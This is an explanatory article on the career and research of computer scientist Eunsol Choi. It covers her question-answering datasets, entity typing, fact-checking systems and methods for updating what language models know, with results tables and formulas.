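# Eunsol Choi: career and research from the University of Washington to UT Austin and NYU

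## Studies at Cornell and the University of Washington, to 2019

Eunsol Choi is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the study of how programs can handle human language. She finished a PhD at the University of Washington in 2019, spent a year at Google AI in New York, and became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin in 2020. In 2024 she moved to New York University (NYU), where she is an assistant professor of computer science and data science, according to the university's *Member Profile*.

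Most of her work concerns question answering, in which a system answers questions put in ordinary language. The answer may come from a given text, a collection of documents or what the system learned in training. In her recent work the system is usually a language model, a program that learns from text to predict the next word or a missing one and can therefore produce text and answer questions. Many of the questions are about entities, which are particular named things such as people, places, companies or products. The systems of her student years were smaller, and most did a single task. Researchers had to collect examples of that task, with correct answers, before they could train or test a system. A good part of her doctoral work went into building such datasets.

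### Education

Choi received a BA in computer science and mathematics from Cornell University in 2012. She entered the field there while working with Lillian Lee. In the acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Learning To Understand Entities In Text* (2019), she thanks Lee for teaching her principles early on and giving her a first sense of what taste in research is.

Her advisers at Washington were Luke Zettlemoyer and Yejin Choi. ("Choi" alone means Eunsol Choi here.) The CV Choi posted in December 2023 gives the year she finished her doctorate but not the year she began. She very probably started in the autumn of 2012, since she was an engineering intern at Bloomberg that summer and published with Zettlemoyer in 2013.

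She had already interned as an engineer at Sentrana in 2010. During her PhD she did two research internships, at the University of Southern California in 2014 and at Google in Mountain View in the spring of 2016. Her hosts at Google, Jonathan Berant, Jakob Uszkoreit and Daniel Hewlett, also co-authored her 2017 paper on answering questions about long documents. Facebook then gave her a graduate fellowship for 2018–19. The company's page about her describes her aim as turning the findings, facts and opinions in text into structured records that people can search with ordinary questions.

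### Hedges, hoaxes and propaganda

In her first paper, *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) asked whether articles for and against genetically modified crops differ in how scientific they sound. They proposed to find out by counting hedges, which are phrases such as "it seems that" that writers use to avoid fully committing to a statement. First they had to check whether scientists hedge more than journalists, which earlier scholars disagreed about. They gathered 648 scientific abstracts and 928 US newspaper articles about these crops, and two people labelled a sample of 200 sentences by hand.

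The two agreed on 153 sentences, of which 20% of the scientific sentences and 28% of the newspaper sentences expressed uncertainty. This is the reverse of what the usual account predicts, but with fewer than 80 sentences on each side the difference was not statistically significant. The team also trained a program on biology papers and Wikipedia to find hedges in the whole collection, but it did not work reliably on writing about crops. The team therefore never compared the two camps. Choi and colleagues said so and released the data for others to try.

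Five years later, *Truth of Varying Shades* (2017), by Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, included hedges in a much larger study of untrustworthy writing. It compared about 14,000 articles from established news sources with some 60,000 from seven unreliable sites, which were sorted into satire (*The Onion*, for example), hoaxes and propaganda. The study counted how often each kind of article used words from various lists. Words like "you" were 6.7 times as frequent in the unreliable articles as in the trusted ones, and "I" about twice as frequent. Modal adverbs such as "inevitably" were 2.6 times as frequent and hedges 1.2 times, while numbers were only 0.43 times as frequent. However, these were counts per article, and the propaganda pieces were much longer than the trusted news (857 and 1,169 words on average at the two sites, against 541), so the small ratios, including the one for hedges,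 deserve less weight than the large ones.

The team then trained a classifier to sort articles into the four types from their words and short phrases. They measured it by F1, which combines precision P (the share of a system's outputs that are right) and recall R (the share of right answers that the system finds) into one number, 2PR/(P + R). The classifier scored 91% on new articles from the sites it had trained on and 65% on articles from sites it had never seen, compared with 26% for random guessing. The drop suggests that much of the first score came from recognising the house style of particular sites.

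Judging single statements was far harder. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site run by journalists, rates public figures' statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants-on-Fire". The study included the claim that you cannot get Ebola "from just riding on a plane or a bus", which PolitiFact rated "Mostly True" because its accuracy depends heavily on the word "just". The team collected 4,366 direct quotations and kept each speaker's quotations together so that no model was tested on a speaker from its training data. The best model reached an F1 of 22% on the six-point scale and 56% when separating only the truer half of the scale from the falser half. Always choosing the most common rating scores 6% and 39%, respectively.

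The result probably could not have been much better, because the models used only the wording of a claim, and a false sentence can have exactly the same style as a true one. Choi's later fact-checking work at Austin uses outside evidence.

### Questions written before anyone chose the text

In 2017 the standard test of machine reading was SQuAD, a dataset of questions that paid workers had written while reading a short Wikipedia passage. People who write questions this way tend to reuse the passage's words, so a program can answer many of them by matching strings. In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) separated question writing from the choice of text. They collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites questions and answers that enthusiasts had written for fun, then used a program to search for evidence.

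The program sent each question, without its answer, to the Bing search engine, removed trivia sites from the results and downloaded the top ten pages. It added the Wikipedia articles on any entities that the question mentioned, then kept only the documents that contained the answer word for word. This left 95,956 questions and 662,659 documents, which averaged almost 2,900 words each.

Nobody had read all these documents, so the method relies on distant supervision, the assumption that a document containing the answer string answers the question. This assumption can fail. For example, *The Guns of Navarone* is the answer to a question about which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese campaign of the Second World War. A page that only names the film and its director contains the answer string but doesn't mention the campaign. To measure how often this happens, the team had a person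 check more than 2,300 questions. The documents contained enough information to answer about 80% of those with Wikipedia evidence and 75% of those with web pages.

A simple classifier got 23% of the Wikipedia questions exactly right, BiDAF got 40%, and the human reader got about 80%. BiDAF was one of the best neural networks on SQuAD, where it got 68%. Bad evidence explained little of the gap, since BiDAF got only 45% on the subset of questions that the human reader had confirmed as answerable. Length had a larger effect. The network could process only the first 800 words of a document, and its accuracy fell from 50% on questions of five words or fewer to 32% on questions of twenty or more. About 40% of the questions also required combining facts from several sentences, over three times the share in SQuAD.

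Choi, He and colleagues (2018) built *QuAC* (Question Answering in Context), a dataset based on how people usually ask questions. Unlike trivia writers, most people do not know the answer when they ask, and they usually have a second question once they hear the reply. The team included people from Washington, Stanford, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

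They paired two paid workers online, a "student" and a "teacher", and gave them one section of a Wikipedia article to talk about. The student saw the article's opening paragraph and the section's heading. Only the teacher saw the section itself. A dialogue then went like this:

1. The student typed any question.
2. The teacher marked a passage of at most 30 words in the section as the answer, or replied that it held no answer. Teachers could not answer in their own words, which made scoring simpler.
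3. The teacher added signals: yes or no where that applied, and whether the topic was worth a follow-up question.
4. The student, now knowing a little more, asked the next question.
5. The dialogue ended after twelve answered questions, after more than two unanswerable ones, or when either worker chose to stop.

In one dialogue about the "Origin & History" section of an article on Daffy Duck, the student asked where the character came from and learned that he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*. The student then asked what he was like "in that episode" and whether he was the star, and both questions depend on the earlier exchange to make sense. When the student asked who the star was, the teacher had to reply that there was no answer because the section did not name one.

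The finished dataset has 13,594 dialogues and 98,407 questions, a fifth of them unanswerable. In a sample of 100 questions, 86 depended on context, either the article's subject or something said earlier in the dialogue. Entertainers are overrepresented among the subjects because pilot studies had shown that workers need less background knowledge to ask good questions about people, and later filtering increased their share.

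Choi and colleagues scored systems by F1, a measure of how many words their answers shared with human answers. A strong reading model scored 50 when it saw each question in isolation and 60 when it also received information from the two previous turns. People scored 81. The gap looked even wider over whole conversations. The better model matched an average person on 55% of individual questions, but it did so on every question in only 4% of dialogues.

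These numbers are now out of date. Choi wrote in her 2019 thesis that neural networks had already reached human accuracy on tests whose answers are passages of a text, and the language models of 2026 are far better than the systems of 2017 and 2018 at reading documents and answering questions about them. QuAC was still in use in 2022, when *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a broad comparison of large models, gave each model the section, at least two earlier questions with their answers, and the next question to answer.

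### Entity types and the thesis

Answering a question like "Who was the victim?" requires knowing what type of thing each person or object in a text is. Earlier systems chose from short, fixed lists of types that were too coarse. In OntoNotes, a widely used dataset, more than half of the examples were labeled "other". *Ultra-Fine Entity Typing* (Choi, Levy and colleagues, 2018) instead allowed about 10,000 common noun phrases as types, and it covered pronouns and descriptions as well as names.

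In the sentence "They have been asked to appear in court to face the charge," the task is to say what "they" refers to, and the labels are *person*, *accused*, *suspect* and *defendant*. These can be inferred only from the mentions of the court and the charge. Context also determines which type to choose when several are equally true of someone. In a sentence about donations to fight malaria, Bill Gates should be labeled a philanthropist, not an inventor.

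Five workers each gave at least one general and two specific types for the marked phrase. A program added synonyms and broader terms, five other workers judged every type, and the team kept those that at least three accepted. This produced about 6,000 examples with an average of five types each. The types are more varied than those in OntoNotes, since covering 80% of the examples takes 429 types rather than four.

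Six thousand examples cannot teach a model 10,000 types, so the team looked for free training material. Their best idea was the head word, the main noun of a phrase. "The incumbent chairman of the African Union" is a chairman, and the phrase itself says so. A program collected 20 million examples of this kind, plus about five million from links to Wikipedia and existing databases. There is a snag. A phrase with the head word "inventor" does not mention that an inventor is a person, and a model trained naively would learn that "person" is wrong there. The team therefore split the types into general, fine and ultra-fine, and computed the training error as

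J = J(general)·1(general) + J(fine)·1(fine) + J(ultra-fine)·1(ultra-fine)

where each 1(·) equals one if the example has at least one label of that kind and zero if it has none. A missing label at another level then costs the model nothing.

The model reached a precision of 47% and a recall of 24%, for an F1 of 32, against 24 for an earlier model trained on the same data. Its F1 was far higher on general types (61) than on ultra-fine ones (15), mostly because it predicted conservatively and left out the specific types. About half of the precision errors that the team checked were correct types that no annotator had supplied, such as *man* for a "he" in a report on a tennis match. The small hand-labelled set mattered most. Without its 2,000 training examples, F1 on the development data fell from 31 to 22, despite the 25 million automatically labelled ones.

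Incomplete lists of types remained a concern after much larger models arrived. *Creating a Fine Grained Entity Type Taxonomy Using LLMs* (2024) takes a sentence about a pulsating star from the dataset and argues that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, would readily produce "sun" or "star" but omit "celestial body" and "object". The argument rests on this one example, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

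Of these studies, only the one on entity typing forms a chapter of the thesis. Choi argues in the thesis that text holds two kinds of information about entities, what it states and what a reader can infer, and that programs should extract both into a structured form. This is difficult because labelled examples are scarce and no fixed list of categories covers what people write. A newspaper may call a city "relaxed" and "seaside", for example, but the large databases of the time had no entry for either. Each of the three main chapters addresses the scarcity of labelled examples by finding a new source of training data.

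The first of them translates noun phrases into entries for Freebase, a large database of facts, and marks the words for which Freebase has no concept. Choi reports that the method could add up to 12 million facts at 72% accuracy. The second covers entity typing. The last infers from a whole news article who feels positively or negatively about whom. For example, if the United Nations puts an embargo on Eritrea for helping rebels against Somalia's government, a reader infers that the UN favours Somalia, though this is never stated. Choi's model combined clues in the wording with rules from social science, such as that allies tend to share opinions. Its F1 on the main test set was only 38 for positive feelings and 36 for negative ones, two or three points above a model that classified each pair of entities separately.

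Choi explicitly leaves reading comprehension out of her thesis, so TriviaQA and QuAC play little part in it. In the conclusion, however, she concedes that elections, sports competitions and other complex events are hard to fit into any fixed scheme, and that asking questions of the text directly may be more flexible. By 2019, new language models had learned many facts about entities from their training text. Choi writes that these models might come to replace databases like Freebase, but that they could also hallucinate plausible but false facts.

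## Google and the first years at UT Austin, 2019 to 2022

Choi worked as a visiting researcher at Google AI in New York from September 2019 to August 2020. She then joined the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin as an assistant professor. While she was still in New York, the university listed her research interests as reading comprehension, question answering and entity understanding. The CV she posted in 2023 also lists a second stint at Google in 2022.

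Her co-authors at Google included Michael Collins, Jennimaria Palomaki, Jonathan Clark and Tom Kwiatkowski. She had already written two papers with Kwiatkowski as a student at the University of Washington. She worked with the Google group on two problems that had come up in QuAC: how to collect questions from people who do not know the answer, and how to handle a sentence that makes sense only in context.

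### Questions in eleven languages

Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) built *TyDi QA*, a dataset of 204,000 questions in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Russian, Telugu and Thai. They chose languages that differ widely in how they form words and sentences. English is included only to help researchers debug their programs and does not count towards a system's overall score.

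Each question writer saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something they wanted to know that the snippet did not answer. The question could be only loosely related to the snippet. For example, someone who read that an apple is a fruit might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The team then searched Wikipedia in the same language and took the top article. Annotators marked the paragraph that answered the question and the shortest satisfactory answer within it, or reported that no paragraph answered it. Many questions had no answer paragraph, partly because some Wikipedias are small. Annotators found one for 76% of the Arabic questions but only 24% of the Kiswahili ones.

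As in QuAC, the writers had not seen the answers, so their questions are harder to answer by string matching than SQuAD's. In Arabic, a TyDi QA question shares an average of 0.26 words with the text around its answer, compared with 1.29 in XQuAD, a dataset that translators made from SQuAD. Translated questions also tend to keep the word order of the original, and a dataset translated from English is unlikely to contain a question like the Bengali one about what sapodilla, a fruit, tastes like.

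Matching strings is also harder in many of these languages. One Russian question asks how far Uranus is from Earth, and both planets' names end differently in the question and in the passage that answers it. A multilingual version of BERT, a standard language model of the time, reached an F1 of 50 on the shortest answers, compared with 70 for a person. The human score is probably too low, because one annotator was compared with only two others and lost points for reasonable disagreement.

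The many unanswered questions led to XOR-TyDi QA, a follow-up that Choi also co-wrote, in which a system may look for the answer in another language. According to the University of Washington's *xorqa datasheet*, questions go unanswered because the web has much less material in most languages than in English, and that material leans towards the speakers' own culture.

### Sentences that stand alone

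Question-answering systems often show the user a single sentence from a document, which may be unclear on its own. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, defined the task of repairing such sentences. Given a sentence s and the sentences c that come before it, a rewritten sentence s′ is valid if

1. a reader can interpret s′ without any context, and
2. s′ on its own has the same truth-conditional meaning as s has in c, which means roughly that the same facts would make both true.

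For example, a Wikipedia article about Croatia at the FIFA World Cup says, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final", and adds that they lost it to France. To make this sentence stand alone, an editor replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national football team's" and inserts "in the FIFA World Cup" after "thus far". "Thus far" can stay, even though it depends on the date of writing, because the definition assumes that the time and place do not change. The rewritten sentence also does not have to keep what the original only implied. If someone had asked whether Croatia ever won the cup, the original would imply "no", but that is not part of its truth-conditional meaning.

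Annotators worked through thousands of Wikipedia sentences, including 11,290 for training. About 60% could be edited to stand alone, some 30% already did, and annotators gave up on around 10%, often because these were part of a longer story. The best model was the largest version of T5, a language model from Google. Two of the researchers reviewed model and human rewrites of 100 sentences and judged 67.5% of the model's and 78.5% of the annotators' to be correct and sufficient. The model tended to miss ambiguous names when they did not refer to the main subject of the page.

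In a user study with 150 questions, raters preferred the rewritten sentence to the original by 730 votes to 426, with 364 undecided, and to the whole paragraph by 850 to 456. Humans wrote these rewrites, so the study shows that good decontextualization is useful, but not that the model's was good enough. In a second test, searching a collection of sentences rewritten by the model found answers nearly as often as searching the usual 100-word chunks. It took about a tenth of the computation, because the computation needed to read a passage grows with the square of its length.

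A pilot study had found news and literary text much harder than Wikipedia. *Get the gist?* (2023) soon removed the need for thousands of edited examples by using large language models that can do the task with only a few.

### Answers that depend on time and place

At Austin, Choi and Michael Zhang studied questions whose answers depend on when and where they are asked. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) won an outstanding paper award at EMNLP 2021, one of the field's main conferences. It gives the example of someone who asks which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first. The answer is AstraZeneca in South Korea and Pfizer in Australia. Similarly, the answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014.

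Annotators examined about 11,000 questions from existing datasets and found that roughly 16.5% of those in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, had answers that depended on when or where someone asked. For questions that depended on time, workers recorded the current answer, the previous answer and the dates between which each was correct. Questions that depended on place were scarcer because earlier annotators had often rejected them as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi made more by deleting place names from existing questions, and workers then supplied answers for other places.

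They used this data to test whether newer documents are enough to keep a retrieval-augmented system current, as many researchers assumed. Such a system finds relevant documents and gives them to a model together with the question. Zhang and Choi replaced the 2018 copy of Wikipedia in a system trained on questions from about 2018 with a copy from February 2021. Its accuracy on questions whose answers had since changed rose only from 7% to 12%. With the new copy, it correctly answered 27% of the questions whose answers had stayed the same.

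Part of this 15-point gap may come from differences in difficulty between the two groups of questions. But further training on newer answers raised accuracy on the changed questions to 17% and barely affected the others, so training on older answers was part of the problem.

The system also favored some locations when Zhang and Choi did not tell it where the asker was. Its answer was right for the United States 24% of the time, for India 10% and for rarely mentioned places 3%, though the first two figures rest on only 42 and 20 questions. Adding a phrase such as "in Tokyo" to the question raised accuracy on place-dependent questions from 6% to 25%. Adding a phrase such as "as of 2017" did not help on time-dependent questions until the system had trained on questions with such phrases, and even then its accuracy was only 23%, compared with 57% for people.

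### Sources that disagree

An updated encyclopedia can contradict a model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state from its trained weights alone. Documents can also contradict one another. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, studied what a model does in each case. (This is Hung-Ting Chen. The Chen of the fact-checking studies below is Jifan Chen.)

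Their main subject was Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that reads up to 100 retrieved passages and then writes an answer. They kept only questions that it had answered correctly and changed the answer in the passages. For the question of when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, for example, a passage that said 1995 might now say 1936. They then calculated

M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

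where p(original) is the share of questions on which the model still gave the old answer and p(substitute) the share on which it gave the new one. A high M means that the model relied on its memory. An earlier study by other researchers had found an M of 27% with a single passage. With 100 passages, all of them altered, Chen and colleagues found only 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. They attribute the difference to training: a model that nearly always finds the answer in its passages during training learns to copy from them.

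The model relied more on its memory when the passages disagreed. When the team changed the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, the model gave the original answer about twice as often as the substitute on Natural Questions (52% against 25%) and four times as often on TriviaQA (59% against 15%). The team concludes that the model uses parametric knowledge to break ties. Some of this preference probably arose because the random substitutes could be implausible, since it shrank when the substitutes were more realistic. The model also relied mostly on a few passages. Changing the top quarter of the passages altered about 30% of its answers, while changing a random quarter altered 8%.

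Chen and colleagues tested whether a model becomes less confident, as it should, when its sources contradict each other. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On Natural Questions, confidence fell in only about half of the cases (48% when a quarter of the passages conflicted, 50% when three quarters did), so it was nearly useless as a warning. On TriviaQA it fell in 62% to 74% of cases. A separate program they trained to predict whether an answer was right did somewhat better, but its score didn't fall steadily as the conflict grew either.

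The team also negated every sentence that contained the answer, writing, for instance, that the 1995 Bills "did not win" the division. The model still gave the original answer 71% of the time.

The team then tried to teach the separate program to recognise conflicts, so that the system could decline to give a single answer. This worked only for the kind of conflict it had trained on. After training on random substitutes, the program scored 98.6% on new examples of that kind, but 13.6% on ambiguous questions with two valid answers. Training on all the kinds together raised its score on the ambiguous questions to 54%.

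Chen and colleagues warn that their finding about memory may not hold for models with much richer parametric knowledge, which today's models certainly have. Models' memories still conflict with their prompts, and the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common cause. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) describes a similar test on five recent models. It first checks which questions each model can answer from memory, then gives the model a contradictory passage.

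### Checking political claims

In the 2017 study of fake news, Choi and her colleagues tried to rate political statements from their wording alone, with poor results. At Austin she returned to the problem with Jifan Chen and Greg Durrett, this time using evidence. Before searching for evidence, they had to address the fact that one political claim often makes several assertions and implies others.

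For *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) collected 1,200 complex claims from PolitiFact and hired eight annotators with experience in literature or politics. The annotators read each claim and PolitiFact's paragraph justifying its rating, then wrote yes-no questions that the paragraph answered. The resulting dataset, ClaimDecomp, has 6,555 subquestions. One claim, from a Facebook post, was that Nancy Pelosi had bought $1.25 million of Tesla shares the day before Joe Biden ordered all federal vehicles to be electric. A literal subquestion is whether the order requires all federal vehicles to be electric. An implied one is whether the purchase was improper insider trading, which the post doesn't say outright and PolitiFact rejects.

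A typical claim had two literal subquestions and one implied. A language model trained on the dataset produced 74% of the literal subquestions in a test sample but only 18% of the implied ones. Given PolitiFact's justification as well, it produced 95% of the literal subquestions and 50% of the implied ones. This is a circular problem for an automatic system, which needs evidence to generate the good questions it would use to find that evidence.

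Chen and colleagues also tried a very simple way to turn the annotators' answers into a rating. They calculated the share of subquestions with the answer "yes",

v = (1/N) · Σ 1[answer i is "yes"]

and divided the range from 0 to 1 into six equal parts, one for each PolitiFact rating. The result was off by 1.05 steps on average, compared with 1.31 for always choosing the most common rating. The formula counts every question equally, although one false assertion may matter more than two true ones.

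The successor, which came out as a preprint in 2023 and at a conference in 2024, had to find its own evidence on the web. Earlier systems that did this often found articles in which fact-checkers had already judged the claim. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, therefore allowed only pages that predated the claim and excluded fact-checking sites. One of their examples is a statement from October 2016 that emergency-room visits for salmonella and similar illnesses rose after San Francisco banned plastic grocery bags. The system has five steps:

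1. A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, breaks the claim into ten yes-no questions, such as whether San Francisco did ban the bags and whether these visits then increased.
2. The system sends each question to the Bing search engine and keeps ten pages that meet the two restrictions. For the bag claim, this removes a newspaper article from November 2016 that quotes PolitiFact's verdict.
3. It cuts the pages into 30-word pieces, ranks these by how well their words match the questions, adds 150 words of context on either side and keeps the four best extracts.
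4. The language model summarises each extract separately with respect to the claim.
5. A smaller model, trained on 800 rated claims, reads the claim and the summaries and chooses one of the six ratings.

On 200 test claims, the results depended heavily on what the last model could read:

| What the model read | Exact rating | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 25.5% | 68.0% |
| Claim and earlier web pages, without fact-checking sites | 33.0% | 74.5% |
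| Claim and web pages of any date, with fact-checking sites other than PolitiFact | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Claim and PolitiFact's own justification | 57.5% | 93.0% |

Real evidence helped, but open search helped about three times as much, mostly because it found other people's fact-checks. Systems tested with open search therefore look far better than they would on a claim nobody has checked yet. When the system searched for the original claim instead of the subquestions, accuracy fell to 24.5%, no better than with no evidence.

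Chen and colleagues considered the summaries more useful than the ratings and had people check 200 of them. When the language model was given a few examples in its instructions, 82.5% of its summaries were faithful to the source and another 6.5% contained only minor errors. Finding the evidence was harder. For 36 of 50 claims, the summaries left at least one of the human-written subquestions unanswered. Sometimes the system had generated the wrong questions, or questions that were unclear without the claim, a problem that decontextualization addresses. In other cases the information was not on the web, and a fact-checker would have had to call or email someone to get it. The team therefore proposes that fact-checkers use the system as an assistant, changing its questions and searching again until satisfied with the evidence.

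## Updating and checking what language models know: UT Austin, 2022 to 2024

The questions in SituatedQA were mostly about things already covered in a language model's training data, even if the model's answers were out of date. New entities are harder. A model whose training data ends in 2019 contains nothing about COVID-19, and people may keep using it for years because retraining is so expensive. From 2022, Choi, Greg Durrett and their students studied what a model can infer about such an entity, and whether they could add the missing knowledge to the model's weights, a task called knowledge updating or knowledge editing.

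### Entities newer than the model

In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a test from Wikipedia sentences about entities with a known starting date. They took the dates from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used the first sentence of each entity's article as its definition. In sentences from later paragraphs, they hid a few words near the entity's name. One example from 2020 is "mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram ___", with "DNA inside the cell" hidden. The dataset has about 35,000 such sentences on 2,106 entities from 2017 to 2021, and 8,000 more on well-known entities of any age. It leaves out people because a birth year does not show when someone became prominent.

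The team scored models by perplexity, which is low when a model gives the hidden words a high probability. If the hidden words consist of n tokens (words or pieces of words), then

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | context))

so a model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20.

T5's perplexity on entities from 2020 and 2021, which could not have appeared in its training data, fell from 19.4 to 13.6 when the definition came first. On well-known entities it fell less, from 13.0 to 11.0, presumably because T5 had already learned much of the information in the definition. Two other models, BART and GPT-Neo, showed the same pattern. But the definition of a random other entity also lowered T5's perplexity on the new entities, to 17.3, so over a third of its gain on them may have had nothing to do with information about them. Random definitions made BART and GPT-Neo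 worse.

### Can you watch a TV show?

Earlier studies of knowledge editing had mostly checked whether a model could restate a new fact in other words, and whether the edit had changed anything else. In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could also draw inferences from the new fact, which they call propagation. For example, a model that learns that something is a TV show should infer that you can watch it.

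Each of their examples has a definition d, a probe sentence x and the correct completion y. A method may use only d to change the model's weights. The update succeeds if the model then gives y a higher probability after x, and it has good specificity if the model's predictions about other entities don't change.

The easier of their two tests, Entity Inferences, has 170 handwritten multiple-choice examples about TV shows, natural disasters and invented people. A model that has learned that *Dracula* is a horror series should complete "Dracula makes me ___" with "scared" and not "athletic". The harder test uses 1,000 sentences from Entity Cloze By Date. One of them includes "Brexit and the end of ___", where the answer is "free movement". Guessing that from a definition of Brexit takes some knowledge of the European Union. Brexit counts as a new entity because Britain left in January 2020,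 although people had been writing about it for years. The team also looked separately at 152 easy sentences whose hidden words appear in the definition.

They compared four approaches:

- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the definition, changing either all the weights or only the last layer.
- MEND uses a second, specially trained network to turn the fine-tuning update into a narrower edit.
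- ROME treats part of the model as a store of facts filed by subject, and overwrites the entry for one subject.
- Prompting leaves the weights alone and puts the definition in front of the probe sentence.

The results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, were as follows. Higher accuracy and lower perplexity are better.

| Method | Entity Inferences, accuracy | Same test, other entities | Wikipedia sentences, perplexity | Easy sentences, perplexity |
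|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 34.1% | 34.1% | 38.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 57.7% | 18.3% | 36.8 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 48.8% | 16.4% | 38.7 | 19.6 |
| MEND | 41.8% | 34.4% | 48.6 | 12.6 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% | 22.5 | 3.2 |

Fine-tuning looks nearly as good as prompting in the first column, but it almost halved the model's accuracy on other entities. On the real Wikipedia sentences, fine-tuning improved perplexity by 2 points, compared with 16 for prompting, and MEND made it worse. ROME raised the accuracy of another model, GPT2-XL, from 32.9% to 54.3% on Entity Inferences with little damage elsewhere. But ROME needs facts in a fixed subject-relation-object form, and its perplexity on the Wikipedia sentences was over 100.

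The last column explains much of this. Training on a definition makes the words of that definition more likely, which helps when the answer is among them. When the answer wasn't in the definition, fine-tuning barely changed GPT-Neo's perplexity on the Wikipedia sentences, and training for longer made it worse. The prompt results show that the definitions contained useful information and that the models could reason from it, but the updating methods failed to store it in the weights in a usable form.

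Onoe and colleagues point out that prompting is not a full solution, because a longer prompt takes more computation every time anyone uses the model. The added computation grows with the number of new entities, whereas changing the weights takes extra computation only once.

### Teaching a model to act as if it had read the definition

If a model behaves well with the definition in its prompt, one can train it to behave the same way without the definition. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, did this with two copies of the same model, a "teacher" M_t that sees the definition d and a "student" M_s that does not. The aim is for M_s(x) to match M_t(x | d) on any text x about the entity. The method works like this:

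1. A language model reads the definition and writes five short continuations of it. For ChatGPT, which was new at the time, a continuation might say that ChatGPT can respond to questions. If a continuation does not name the entity, the team adds the name at the front.
2. The teacher reads the definition followed by a continuation c, and the student reads only c. At each position, both give a probability for every possible next token.
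3. The program measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, counting only positions after the entity's name. Before the name, the student has no way of knowing what the text is about, and training it there could alter its predictions on all sorts of other text.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference, and leaves the teacher alone. It repeats this several times for each continuation.

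The loss that step 4 reduces is

L = (1/(|c| − ℓ)) · Σ D_KL( M_t(x_j | d) ‖ M_s(x_j) ), for j from ℓ + 1 to |c|

where |c| is the length of the continuation in tokens, ℓ is the position where the entity's name ends, and x_j is the continuation up to position j. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log(P(v)/Q(v)), summed over all tokens v

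It is zero when P and Q are the same. So the student learns a lot where the definition changes the prediction of the next word, and nothing elsewhere. In one continuation, for example, the word "Dhaka" became much more likely once the model was given a definition that mentions Bangladesh. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same continuations raises the probability of every word in them, relevant or not.

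The team tested the method on Wikipedia sentences about entities from 2022. These are the perplexities for GPT-Neo and the larger LLaMA-2, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Method | GPT-Neo | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 25.3 | 7.8 |
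| Definition in the prompt | 21.9 | 7.2 |

When GPT-3.5, a stronger model, wrote the continuations, distillation achieved about 60% of the improvement that prompting gave. Perplexity on unrelated sentences fell slightly, from 26.1 to 25.6 for GPT-Neo, so distillation did not reduce specificity. This suggests that the student also learned a little of Wikipedia's style. On Entity Inferences, GPT-Neo reached 65.9%, above the 60.0% for prompting, while its accuracy on other entities dropped only from 34.1% to 32.5%. GPT-3.5's continuations may have helped here by including information that the definition does not contain.

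Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether the knowledge comes from the definition or from the continuations. When they gave GPT-Neo's teacher the definition of a different entity, perplexity rose to 33.6, worse than with no update. When they kept the correct definition but used continuations about other entities, with the correct entity's name added at the start, perplexity still fell to 26.7. The knowledge therefore comes mostly from the definition, and the continuations mainly give the teacher occasions to apply it.

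The distillation method could add up to 150 entities at once, though specificity fell somewhat for GPT-Neo. MEMIT, a successor to ROME designed for mass edits, raised perplexity when more than 25 entities were added together. Distillation was less effective at planting false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, succeeding 79% of the time compared with 100% for ROME. Both methods badly disrupted the model's knowledge of related facts.

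These models were small even for 2023, and a one-sentence definition is not much to learn. The remaining performance gap with prompting is a more serious limitation. Choi's group returned to propagation at NYU with a method called PropMEND.

### Facts that expire

All these methods need someone to notice that the world has changed and to supply the new fact. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) takes a more modest approach, estimating how long a fact is likely to stay true and so which of a model's answers are probably out of date. "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", for instance, stays true for four years. If the model was trained longer ago than its answer is predicted to stay true, the system lowers the model's confidence in that answer.

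They trained small models to predict durations from Wikidata timelines and from news sentences that mention a length of time, such as a report of a goalkeeper's new 12-month contract. On facts from SituatedQA, 65% of predictions came within three years of the truth, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. Some errors were very large, though, and the average was more than eight years.

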